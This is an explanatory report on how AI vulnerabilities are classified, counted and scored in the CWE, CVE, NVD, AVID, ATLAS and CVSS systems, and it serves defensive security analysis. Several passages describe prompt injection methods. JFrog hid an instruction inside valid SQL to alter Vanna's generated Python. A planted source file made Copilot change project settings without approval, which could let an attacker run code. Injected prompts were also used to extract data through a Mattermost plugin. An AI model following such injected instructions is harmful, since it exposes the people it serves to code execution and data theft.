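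| CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges) | Letting the code read passwords that it doesn't need | Remove that permission |

MITRE recommends CWE-94 for this case, though it is a slightly awkward fit. It covers programs that build code from outside input and fail to neutralise special elements that could change what the code does. That describes a line of code that a developer writes with a gap for a customer's name. The spreadsheet assistant has no such line, because the model writes all of the code. A narrower class, CWE-95, covers input that reaches a function for evaluating code at run time, such as Python's "eval", and would be more precise if the assistant used such a function.

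CWE-77 is ambiguous here because MITRE also treats a prompt as a command to the model. In *CWE-1426*, MITRE advises using CWE-77 for most prompt injection and considering CWE-78 if the attack reaches the operating system. CWE-77 on a record could therefore mean that hostile text got into a prompt or that the application ran a hostile command. MITRE wrote this advice in July 2024, four months before it published CWE-1427, a narrower form of CWE-77 for prompts. The advice was still there in April 2026, so an analyst who follows it may overlook CWE-1427.

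CWE-1427 is also difficult to apply to the supplier's note. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the copy of the entry in the European vulnerability database GCVE, includes MITRE's example of an application that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. Users are supposed to enter two identifiers, but an attacker follows one with a request for a pirate-style poem about parrots. The developer can fix this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. The spreadsheet assistant has no equivalent pattern to enforce, because a spreadsheet cell can hold any sentence.

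MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective against this weakness. That seems optimistic for free text because, according to the same entry, a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. MITRE also cautions that the root cause may be a different weakness when the hostile text comes from a third-party source the application should not have trusted. The supplier's note may be such a case, but MITRE does not name the class to use instead.

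One way to choose between the classes is to imagine fixing each mistake alone. If the developer kept the supplier's note out of the prompt, a malicious user could still ask the assistant for harmful code directly, and the application would run it. If the developer instead ran all model-written code in isolation, with no passwords or network access, neither the supplier nor the user could steal the passwords this way. This comparison favours CWE-94, perhaps with CWE-250 alongside it. CWE-1427 also has a case because the attack starts with that weakness, and analysts often look for the earliest mistake when tracing a root cause. A CVE record can list more than one class, so a CNA can enter CWE-94 and add CWE-1427 if the application also mixed outside text with its instructions.

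### Why MITRE discourages CWE-1426

CWE-1426 covers a product that uses a generative AI component it cannot directly control and fails to check the component's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy. The spreadsheet assistant fits this description, but MITRE labels the entry "Discouraged", which means that analysts should not use it to classify real vulnerabilities. The label is advice, so CNAs can still put the class on a record. MITRE labels CWE-1427 "Allowed".

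MITRE gives potential major changes and frequent misinterpretation as its reasons for labeling the entry "Discouraged". Members of CWE's AI working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024, and they and the project's leaders decided to publish it quickly and add to it later. The first published version, in CWE 4.15, already had the label, so MITRE had doubts before any CNA could have misused the class.

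CWE-1426 concerns only the checking of output, but people may misread it as covering anything harmful that an AI product produces. MITRE asks analysts to look first for a well-known weakness underneath. It compares many prompt injection flaws with second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker first gets a program to store a piece of text, such as a user name containing SQL. Another part of the program later takes the name from the database, trusts it because it came from there, and builds a query with it. The flaw is still SQL injection, CWE-89, even though the text was stored first. When hostile text passes through a language model, the weakness it finally exploits is often a well-known one too.

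CWE-1426 does cover some failures that the older injection classes don't. For example, a support assistant might include insulting or confidential material in its answers, against its operator's policy. No interpreter runs the output, so neither code injection nor command injection applies. Such failures are a reason to keep the entry, though some would not count as vulnerabilities under the CVE rules, and others might fit an existing class for information disclosure.

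CWE-1426 appears to keep its "Discouraged" label in the newest version, CWE 5.0. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* shows the label in CWE 4.20, from April 2026, and MITRE released 5.0 on 28 October, according to its *News & Events* (2026). MITRE's list of changes between the two versions shows that CWE-1426's notes on maintenance and research gaps changed. It shows no change to the entry's mapping notes, which hold the label, though it does show changed mapping notes for many other entries.

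CWE 5.0 also introduced a relationship called "Overlaps" for classes that cover some of the same weaknesses. It seems to suit CWE-1426 and CWE-94, but MITRE's list shows no change to CWE-1426's relationships.

### How one weakness leads to another

MITRE's example for CWE-1426 combines it with another weakness class. MITRE calls this a chain, meaning a set of weaknesses that an attacker must be able to reach one after another to have an exploitable vulnerability. A chain can lie within a single vulnerability that has one record, whereas the attack on GLPI used two vulnerabilities, each with its own record.

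One example is CVE-2024-3402, a vulnerability in a graphical interface for ChatGPT. The program checked user input but did not properly check the model's responses, so an attacker who could get a script into a response could make a user's browser run it as part of the page. This is cross-site scripting (CWE-79), which can let an attacker act as the user on that site. MITRE lists CWE-1426 as the first weakness and CWE-79 as the result.

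Developers can reliably prevent cross-site scripting by encoding characters such as angle brackets, so that the browser displays a script as text, whatever the model writes. MITRE recommends another established class, CWE-116, when a product should have encoded a model's output but didn't. Encoding can't solve the spreadsheet assistant's problem, because its feature depends on running the code.

CVE-2024-5565 is a closer match to the spreadsheet assistant. It affects a library that uses a language model to write SQL and presents the results as charts. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the library run arbitrary Python instead of the chart code. MITRE describes this as a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-94. MITRE leaves out CWE-1426, although the library presumably also failed to check the model's output. If MITRE's analysts can reasonably skip this middle step, other analysts will probably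 disagree about when to include it.

### Records that use CWE-1426 anyway

In mid-2026, GCVE listed three CVE records that CNAs had assigned to the discouraged class, CWE-1426. One came from Microsoft and two from Mattermost, which makes a team messaging program.

| Record | What the CNA described | Classes on the record | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62453 (GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code) | An authorised attacker can bypass a security feature locally | CWE-1426 and CWE-693 | Unclear from the description |
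| CVE-2025-31363 (Mattermost) | A user can extract data through prompt injection in an AI plugin | CWE-1426 | CWE-918, perhaps with CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2025-55074 (Mattermost) | Users can find out when others have read a channel | CWE-1426 | CWE-862 |

In November 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-62453, a vulnerability in the AI coding assistant Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code. The record lists two weakness classes, CWE-1426 and CWE-693. Its one-sentence description mostly repeats the name of CWE-1426 and adds that an attacker can bypass a security feature, without identifying the feature or explaining what the model's output had to contain. CWE-693 means only that a protection mechanism failed. Microsoft rated the possible harm to integrity as High, so the output could probably change something important, but readers can't tell whether it could run code. Without that detail,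 they can't judge whether CWE-94 would have been a better choice or whether one of the listed weaknesses led to the other.

The record also lists only Visual Studio Code, in versions before 1.105.0, as the affected product, though GitHub Copilot appears in the title and description. A scanning tool that matches product names would find the flaw on machines with the editor, which is probably the right result, but someone filtering records by product for all of Copilot's flaws would miss it.

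CVE-2025-31363, from April 2025, gives enough detail to check the classification. Mattermost's AI plugin had a tool for working with Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and the tool did not restrict which internet domains the model could make it contact. A user with an account could inject instructions into a prompt to extract data from a server that the victim had access to. The model's output supplied the address, but the missing safeguard was a list of permitted addresses. That is the usual remedy for CWE-918, server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches whatever address it receives without checking that the destination is an expected one. MITRE describes a similar flaw in another product, CVE-2023-32786, as a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-918.

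CWE-1426 looks plainly wrong for CVE-2025-55074, from November 2025. Mattermost describes a failure to enforce access permissions on its Agents plugin, which let users learn when other people had read a channel, and doesn't mention model output. CWE-862, missing authorisation, covers products that fail to check whether someone may see a piece of information, and would fit much better. Mattermost may have chosen CWE-1426 because the flaw was in an AI plugin. Three records are too few to give an error rate, but this is the kind of mistake MITRE warned about.

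### What a search by class would miss

A security manager who searched GCVE's list for CWE-1426, hoping to find every known flaw in which a program trusted a language model's output, would get only the three records above. Their CNAs describe none of these flaws as allowing code execution, and one seems to have nothing to do with model output. The search would miss the charting library's flaw, CVE-2024-5565. It would also miss CVE-2024-3402, even though MITRE uses that record to illustrate CWE-1426.

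Searching for CWE-94 should find more of the flaws that let a model's output run code, but it mixes them with ordinary code injection in programs that contain no AI, because the class does not show whether a model was involved. Cisco, whose staff help lead CWE's AI working group, notes that MITRE has added AI-related examples to the entries for SQL injection, code injection and path traversal (CWE-22), which means tricking a program into opening files outside the folder it should use. The manager would need to search all of these classes, plus those for shell commands and cross-site scripting, and then look for words such as "LLM" or "prompt" in the descriptions. That would still miss any record whose description doesn't mention the model.

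MITRE's preference for older classes therefore has a drawback. CWE-94 is more helpful than CWE-1426 to the developer who has to repair the flaw, because it leads to the step that needs to change. But it doesn't record that AI was involved, which is the one detail needed by someone studying how often applications trust models too much. Listing both classes would serve both readers, but it would go against MITRE's advice. A marker for AI involvement, separate from the weakness class, would avoid the conflict.

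Searches by name became less reliable with CWE 5.0 because MITRE shortened many official names. For instance, it removed "Code Injection" from the name of CWE-94. The CWE numbers did not change, so they are safer search terms.

### How OWASP's category LLM05 differs

OWASP's LLM05, Improper Output Handling, describes almost the same problem as CWE-1426, and security teams may see the two labels together. LLM05 is a category in a list of risks for applications built on language models. It is meant to help developers anticipate problems, and it doesn't classify individual flaws. The flaws that can arise at the destinations OWASP lists for model output fall under at least CWE-78, CWE-79, CWE-89 and CWE-22.

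LLM05's breadth is useful when a team is designing a product, because a developer can go through every place where the model's text ends up and ask what would happen if an attacker had written it. But the category is too broad to suggest a repair for a specific flaw, since the right fix for a browser does little for a shell. LLM05 also doesn't list affected products or versions, so a team can't use it to check whether its own software is vulnerable.

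The label is also less stable than a CWE number. MITRE's entry for CWE-1426 cites the OWASP category by its 2024 label, LLM02 (Insecure Output Handling), rather than LLM05. A company that recorded "LLM02" in 2024 would need to note the edition. A security report can reasonably use LLM05 to explain the kind of risk to managers, and CWE-94 or another specific class to tell developers what to fix.

### The other AI entries, and the gap for model extraction

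CWE-1039, one of two further CWE entries specific to AI, covers products that use machine learning to recognise images, sounds or similar inputs, but fail to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. A record for the T-shirt that hid its wearer from image detectors would probably go here. The entry is more abstract than MITRE prefers for classifying vulnerabilities, so a security manager would learn little from it about which model or kind of input was at fault.

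CWE-1434 covers unsafe settings for generating output. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much a model's choice of words varies. A poor value can produce too many wrong or unexpected answers. The CWE Program (2025) announced this entry in September 2025 in version 4.18. It could apply to the spreadsheet assistant if an extreme setting made the model write harmful code by accident. However, CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail* (2025) reproduces MITRE's warning that vulnerability reports may focus on the harm, such as code execution, and leave out the settings that contributed to it. A researcher testing a product from outside may be unable to see those settings.

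In April 2026, MITRE grouped 17 weaknesses into a view for AI products. A view helps people browse the catalogue, but a vulnerability record can't use it as a weakness class. Only four of the 17 are specific to AI: CWE-1039, CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434. The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses, including code injection, missing authorisation and unnecessary privileges. This fits MITRE's observation that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities come from mistakes common to most kinds of software.

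None of the 17 describes model extraction. CWE 5.0 added 16 weaknesses to the catalogue, but MITRE's list of changes shows no new member in the AI-specific group, where an entry for copying a model would most naturally belong. The closest general class is CWE-202, exposure of sensitive information through data queries, which covers people working out confidential details from the answers to queries they are allowed to make. That resembles what happened to the lender, although the class was written with databases of personal information in mind. CWE-799, improper control of interaction frequency, could apply to a service that lets one customer send millions of prompts.

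Model extraction is hard to classify in CWE because it is an attack, and CWE catalogues the mistakes that make attacks possible. MITRE acknowledges that the two are still hard to separate for AI. The lender's mistake, if it made one, was to return exact probabilities, since no realistic query limit would have stopped someone who needed only three answers to copy the model. For a large language model, the mistake might instead be the lack of a query limit. A supplier could also argue that there was no mistake.

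## How many AI weaknesses reach the public records, and how complete are those records?

AI-related flaws make up roughly 1.6% to 3.3% of recent CVE records, depending on what counts as AI. Most of them are ordinary software flaws in AI products, and attacks on models account for about 0.5% of all records. No one has a good measure of how many AI flaws go unrecorded. Existing records vary in completeness, and since April 2026 NVD has enriched only those it considers priorities.

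### Counting the records

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. The models worked in an actor-critic arrangement, where one proposes a category and another checks it.

| Group | Share of all records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
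| AI supply chain (traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on) | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI (attacks aimed at the AI itself) | 0.52% | 670 |
| Both together | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Shares this small are sensitive to sorting mistakes. About 126,000 records fell outside both AI groups. Wrongly sorting 0.5% of that number into the adversarial group would add 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole group contains. The models could also miss AI flaws whose CVE descriptions are too short to mention an AI model. Maugeri recommends adding the full text of suppliers' advisories and using more advanced models.

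Output injection doesn't clearly belong to either group. The spreadsheet assistant's flaw is code injection, but an attack on it can begin with prompt injection, so a careful analyst could choose either group. As a result, neither count shows how common output injection is.

Maugeri then matched the adversarial records to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD. The taxonomy, set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first separates attacks on predictive systems from attacks on generative ones, then divides each group by the attacker's aim, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its answers or extracting private information. Maugeri found some categories underrepresented in the CVE list and called for more research and more detailed reporting on them.

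A category can have few records even if the attack is common. Suppliers of hosted models, for instance, may not publish a record at all. The taxonomy's categories also overlap, which *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises as confusing for practitioners, so some records may be in a neighbouring category.

Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro report a larger total in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. They searched CVE records for keywords and had a language model check the matches. Their yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 5,513 AI-related records out of 167,160, or 3.3%.

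Hardware probably explains much of the difference. Just over half of the 6,086 AI-related records that Girnus and colleagues found from 2018 to 2025 concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including NVIDIA's drivers. Many people would not consider a graphics driver flaw an AI weakness. Without this group, 2,959 records remain. Even if all of them dated from 2021 or later, they would make up 1.8% of that period's records, close to Maugeri's figure.

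The counts also rise when someone looks for flaws. AI-related records jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited its TensorFlow library. The increase to 2,130 in 2025 seems to have broader causes. Records for language model tools and applications alone rose from 419 to 756 in a year.

### Problems that developers discuss but don't record

Developers often discuss security problems in public without anyone requesting a CVE identifier. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and from linked projects on GitHub. They labelled 723 posts by hand and used them to train a small language model to recognise security discussions. The final collection held 312,868 security discussions, of which only 320, about one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE identifier.

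Discussions and vulnerabilities don't correspond one to one, so this doesn't mean that 99.9% of AI vulnerabilities go unrecorded. After someone published malicious versions of the Ultralytics package that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners, several projects that used the package opened their own discussions about the attack. Conversely, a single discussion in the Triton project listed several CVE records.

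Many of the discussions would never qualify for a record. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything that could undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, including accidents. The most common theme in the 753 discussions they read closely was incompatibility, such as a program crashing on an unfamiliar file type, which appeared in 35% of them. Another 24% involved dependencies, most often outdated packages with known vulnerabilities, which need an update rather than a new identifier. The collection also includes proposed code changes and their comments, because GitHub's interface returns these together with problem reports.

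The classifier's errors matter less. While drawing their sample, the researchers found that 13.3% of the posts the classifier had selected were not about security. Removing the same share from the whole collection would leave about 271,000 discussions, and the proportion linked to CVE records would still be close to 0.1%.

The figure can also miss flaws that have a CVE record but never appear in a public discussion, because researchers often report serious flaws privately, as rz did with GLPI. Estimating the share of vulnerabilities that go unrecorded would require grouping the discussions by flaw, discarding those that don't qualify, and looking up the rest in the CVE list.

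The sample is more informative about which problems lack fixes. Nguyen and colleagues counted 164 mentions of problems with models' inputs and outputs, but only 33 mentions of solutions. For problems with data, such as leaks of sensitive information, they counted 77 mentions of problems and 6 of solutions.

Some people who find AI flaws don't know where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers were unaware of the existing channels, and they knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than about AI developers' own forms. Some posted their attacks on social media instead. Someone who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models usually has to report it to each company, because the recipients don't share reports by default.

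The forms also require different information. CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields, while one of OpenAI's has four. Most forms record little about an AI product beyond the model's name, though a developer may also need to know its version and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues built a common form that can send one report to several recipients. The form could reduce the work of reporting, but each recipient still decides whether the flaw deserves a CVE record.

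### What NVD no longer adds

NVD's staff could not keep up with new CVE records. They enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that was about 6,000 fewer than the CVE Program published. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST (2026) therefore announced on 15 April that NVD would prioritise some records and set no date for enriching the others.

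NVD gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used, which NVD aims to enrich within one business day of their listing
- flaws in software used within the US federal government
- flaws in "critical software", which a 2021 executive order defines by features such as elevated privileges or direct access to computing resources

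These criteria don't exclude AI software. A program that runs models on a company's servers could qualify as critical because of its access to computing resources. A small library that turns questions into charts might not qualify for enrichment unless a federal agency uses it. Otherwise, NVD might enrich the record of a flaw in the library only after attackers had exploited it, so people who rely on NVD for warnings would get them late.

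Every record still appears in NVD, and anyone can ask by email for a particular one to be enriched. NIST reviews these requests as its resources allow. It also moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category.

The effect on an AI library's record depends on what other organisations supply.

| Detail missing from NVD | Who else may supply it | What happens if nobody does |
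|---|---|---|
| Severity score | The CNA that wrote the record | A rule to fix every flaw scored 7.0 or higher first will skip this one |
| Weakness class | The CNA | A search for CWE-94 will miss the flaw |
| Standardised product name | Scanner companies, through their own detection rules; the supplier's advisory names the affected package | A tool that matches NVD's product names will raise no alert |

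CISA may also attach an SSVC assessment, as it did for GLPI, but this doesn't replace a product name, which is often the hardest detail to obtain elsewhere. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* calls the change bad news for organisations whose scanning depends on these names. Tenable benefits from this argument because it sells a scanner with its own vulnerability data, but the GLPI case shows the problem is real.

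At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat suggested using package URLs, which identify software by details such as its package manager, name and version. An organisation that lists its software components this way can look for flaws in each one without waiting for NVD to assign a product name. This should suit AI libraries well, since developers usually install them through a package manager. It would help less with a file of model weights that someone has downloaded and renamed.

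NVD also used to publish its own severity score even when the CNA had provided one. It no longer does this routinely, so readers will less often see two scores that disagree. Such disagreement was a useful warning for AI flaws whose impact is hard to judge.

It is hard to tell how many AI-related records lack these details. Girnus and colleagues found a CVSS version 3 score for 3,257 of their 6,086 records, but a weakness class for only 664. The figure of 664 looks too low for the public records. They count 2,373 AI-related records from 2018 to 2023, before NVD's backlog began. NVD staff aimed to analyse every record in those years, so most of these should have a class in NVD, and the researchers' database was probably missing data that NVD had. Among the 664, cross-site scripting was the most common class, with 62 records, followed by code injection with 45.

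### What AVID and ATLAS record

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is one of two public catalogues that cover AI weaknesses the CVE list handles poorly. It accepts ethics and performance problems as well as security problems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an AVID entry about a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. This bias did not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a CNA would probably refuse to issue a CVE record, but a company that sorts customer reviews with the model would want to know about it.

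AVID's taxonomy has separate subcategories for model theft and excessive queries, so an analyst can label model extraction directly, which the CWE catalogue doesn't allow. The taxonomy also records the stage of development at which a problem arises, from defining the business need through to deployment.

AVID is very small, however, so a security team can't treat a missing entry as a sign that a model is safe. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and none from later years. AVID also publishes reports of concrete cases, which may support a vulnerability entry. There were ten reports, including two from 2025, so the project was still active but added little.

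MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' methods by tactic (the attacker's goal at each stage), along with defensive measures and case studies of attacks. A CVE record for the spreadsheet assistant would list the affected versions, whereas ATLAS would help a defender trace the attack from the supplier's note to the stolen passwords. ATLAS can't replace a list of vulnerable products, because one technique may work against hundreds of them. CVE and ATLAS both have an entry on the copying of Proofpoint's email filter.

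ATLAS is larger than AVID and MITRE updates it more often. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. That version also introduced labels for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. One of the labels, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques for the November 2025 version, after an update that added 14 concerning AI agents. MITRE (2026) has since moved to monthly releases and made it easier for outsiders to propose additions.

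Longpre and colleagues counted 53 fields in the ATLAS incident form, 15 of them required, compared with at most 19 in AVID's. The longer form produces more useful reports but probably discourages some people from submitting one.

### How often attackers use these flaws

The security company Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVE records for AI products and reported in 2026 that 4.2% showed evidence of exploitation. Expel examined ten products with about 775 records between them, and selected the three riskiest flaws for nine of the products and the six riskiest for the tenth, Langflow. That makes 33 flaws, or about 4.2% of 775. The percentage therefore depends on how many flaws Expel chose to discuss and is not a real exploitation rate.

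Expel also defines evidence broadly, counting actual attacks, published demonstrations and EPSS scores, which are only forecasts. One of the 33 flaws, in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had an EPSS score below 1%. The denominator is also uncertain, because Expel gives 82 records for the LangChain library in one place and 55 in another.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is stricter evidence because it lists only flaws that are known to have been exploited. Expel found eleven AI-related flaws in it by August 2026. Six were in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications, and two were in LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from different suppliers. The other three were in Ray, MLflow and Trivy. Trivy is a security scanner, not an AI product, so ten would be a fairer count. If all ten are among the 1,250 records that Expel tracks, 0.8% of those records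 are confirmed as exploited.

That is a minimum, since CISA can list only attacks it learns about. Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum described a similar gap for software in general, where the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use.

The known attacks mostly relied on familiar mistakes. Expel traces Langflow's flaws to features that run code or workflows without properly checking who sent the request. LiteLLM's flaws were SQL injection and command injection. None of the cases that Expel describes from the KEV catalogue required the attacker to trick a model.

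Scanners also cover exploited flaws better. Expel checked whether Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published detection rules, and found 94% coverage for the AI-related flaws in the KEV catalogue but only 60% for the 33 flaws it selected. The true coverage may be higher, because Expel counted only one group of Tenable's rules and Qualys rarely makes its identifiers public.

Evidence that attackers use output injection is weaker. Expel warns that attackers could use prompt injection to exploit flaws in LangChain and run code on the host server. One of these flaws, CVE-2023-29374, had an EPSS score of about 40%, but it was not among the KEV entries that Expel found.

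## How severe is a flaw that lets model output run code?

A flaw that lets model output run code usually gets a CVSS base score between 7 and 10, which is High or Critical. Scorers rarely dispute the harm, because someone who can run code with an application's permissions can normally read and change its data and stop the application from working. They disagree more about how difficult the attack is and how far the damage spreads. These judgements can change a score by two points or more, and organisations have published different scores for the same flaw.

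### Four recorded cases

LLMMathChain, a component of the LangChain library for building applications on language models, answered maths questions by having a model write Python and passing it to "exec", a Python function that runs text as code. Anyone who could ask the application a question could try to make the model write something other than arithmetic. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) covers LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. MITRE published it without a severity score and entered "n/a" as the product. NVD supplied the product name and a score of 9.8, as Intruder's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) shows, and CISA added the same score in February 2025.

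ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) labels one proposed code change to LangChain on GitHub as the patch. Another record, NVD's *CVE-2023-38896 Detail*, describes code execution through two other LangChain functions, one of which handles maths prompts, in versions up to 0.0.194.

Vanna, the library behind CVE-2024-5565, lets people question a database in ordinary language. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes the attack. A model first turns the user's question into SQL, and Vanna runs the query. By default, Vanna also charts the results. It builds a second prompt from the question, the SQL and a description of the result's columns, asks the model for Python that draws the chart, and runs that Python with "exec".

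Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, could not simply tell the model to ignore its instructions, because Vanna stopped with an error if the first answer was not valid SQL. They instead asked for a valid query that contained their instruction as ordinary text. The query ran normally, and Vanna copied it into the second prompt, where the instruction changed the Python code that the model wrote. Second-order SQL injection is similar, in that hostile text causes harm when a later step uses it without checking it.

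The researcher Tong Liu independently found the same flaw and reported it through the bug bounty platform Huntr. As a result, the flaw has two CVE records, although the CVE Program aims for one identifier per vulnerability. JFrog published the first in May 2024, and Huntr published the second, CVE-2024-5826, four weeks later. Huntr attributes the flaw to the lack of a sandbox, an isolated environment in which code can do little damage. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening the software. Neither record lists a fixed version.

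CVE-2025-53773 affects the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, an attacker places instructions in a source code file, and Copilot can then change the project's settings file without the developer's approval. This can allow the attacker to run code on the developer's computer. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists Microsoft's severity score and the fixed version.

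The last case, CVE-2025-68664, is a borderline member of this group because the attacker mainly gains secrets. It affects LangChain's serialization, which turns objects in a program's memory into text that the program can store and later restore. LangChain marks its own objects with the key "lc". Two functions failed to escape that key in other data, so LangChain could treat the data as one of its own objects when restoring it. In the CVE Program's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), GitHub refers to user-controlled data and doesn't mention models. Model output would have the same effect if an application saved it in this form.

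Huntr scored its record with CVSS 3.0 and the other scorers used 3.1. All of them entered None for Privileges Required.

| Record | Scorer | Attack Vector | Attack Complexity | User Interaction | Scope | Harm | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 (LangChain maths chain) | NVD and CISA | Network | Low | None | Unchanged | High for all three properties | 9.8 | A code change on GitHub |
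| CVE-2024-5565 (Vanna) | JFrog | Network | High | None | Unchanged | High for all three properties | 8.1 | Hardening guide only |
| CVE-2024-5826 (Vanna, same flaw) | Huntr | Network | Low | None | Unchanged | High for all three properties | 9.8 | Hardening guide only |
| CVE-2025-53773 (Copilot and Visual Studio) | Microsoft | Local | Low | Required | Unchanged | High for all three properties | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 |
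| CVE-2025-68664 (LangChain serialization) | GitHub | Network | Low | None | Changed | High for confidentiality, Low for integrity, None for availability | 9.3 | LangChain 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |

The serialization flaw scores 1.5 points higher than the Copilot flaw because of metrics other than possible harm. Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw's possible harm as High for all three security properties, while GitHub rated the serialization flaw's as High only for confidentiality.

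### How much each judgement changes the score

The effect of each metric is easiest to see when the harm is held constant. With High impact on all three properties and Scope Unchanged, Impact is always 5.873, and only Exploitability varies. For example, changing Attack Complexity to High makes Exploitability 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221. Adding Impact gives 8.094, which rounds up to a score of 8.1.

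| Attack Vector | Attack Complexity | User Interaction | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Low | None | 3.887 | 9.8 |
| Network | Low | Required | 2.835 | 8.8 |
| Network | High | None | 2.221 | 8.1 |
| Local | Low | Required | 1.835 | 7.8 |
| Network | High | Required | 1.620 | 7.5 |
| Local | High | Required | 1.048 | 7.0 |

All six assume that the attacker needs no account. High attack complexity alone lowers the maximum score by 1.7 points and required user interaction alone lowers it by 1.0, but together they lower it by only 2.3 because CVSS multiplies their constants.

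All six scores are at least 7.0. A company that urgently patches everything rated High or above would treat them all alike, while one that rushes only for Critical flaws would do so for just the first. The scoring formula can also give very different flaws the same score. A flaw that gives an attacker full control, but only with some luck and an action by the victim, scores 7.5. The GLPI flaw has the same score, although GitHub scored it only for reading a database.

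### Is an attack that works on some attempts of high complexity?

Language models in applications usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce harmful code on one attempt and a harmless chart on the next. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* sets Attack Complexity to Low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success", and to High if the attacker must first put some measurable effort into the target. One example of High is having to repeat an attack until it wins a race between two processes. An unreliable prompt seems similar because it may also take several attempts. JFrog may have reasoned this way about Vanna, but its record includes no explanation.

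There is also a good argument for Low. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the product's weaknesses and default defences. JFrog needed some ingenuity to get its instruction past the SQL step, but other people can reuse the method and rehearse it on their own copy of Vanna. The rating depends on how often the finished attack works against a new target, and FIRST sets no threshold for that.

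If a prompt works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who can ask ten questions has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), which is close to repeatable success. A supplier who plants a note in a spreadsheet has much worse odds if the manager consults the assistant only once a month. JFrog reports no success rate for Vanna, but an attacker can question the application directly and try again after a failure. Low therefore seems the better rating for attack complexity, which supports Huntr's 9.8.

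FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) settles part of this by counting only defences towards Attack Complexity. Vanna's need for valid SQL is not a defence under that definition, because the product can't query a database without it. A filter that scans prompts for attacks would count as a defence. A model's safety training is harder to classify, because suppliers train models to refuse some harmful requests but don't design every refusal to protect the application.

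The unreliability fits better under Attack Requirements. FIRST's examples for that metric are race conditions and attacks that need a position on the victim's network path, so analysts have to extend the idea to a model's random choices on their own. The choice of metric value has little effect on the score. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-5826 vanna* rates Attack Requirements as None and all harm to the vulnerable system as High in its 4.0 vector, and Mend.io's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) lists a 4.0 score of 9.3. Changing Attack Requirements to Present would lower the score only to 9.2. Under version 3.1, the corresponding disagreement over Vanna lowered the score by 1.7 points and moved the flaw from Critical to High.

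### Does asking the assistant to read a hostile file count as interaction?

Under CVSS 3.1, asking an assistant an ordinary question can count as user interaction. FIRST's definition sets User Interaction to Required if a person other than the attacker must "participate in some manner", whether or not that person was careless. For example, a manager who asks an assistant for the average sale in May participates in the attack if malicious instructions in a supplier's note have no effect until the assistant reads them. Microsoft also chose Required for a Copilot flaw in which a developer has to use the assistant on a project that contains a malicious file.

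Both scorers entered None for user interaction in Vanna, which is correct when attackers type the question themselves, since no one else takes part. If an outsider could also plant text that reaches the prompt when an employee asks a question, that second route to the same "exec" call would require user interaction and score 8.8 instead of 9.8. An analyst who publishes a single score should use the easier route.

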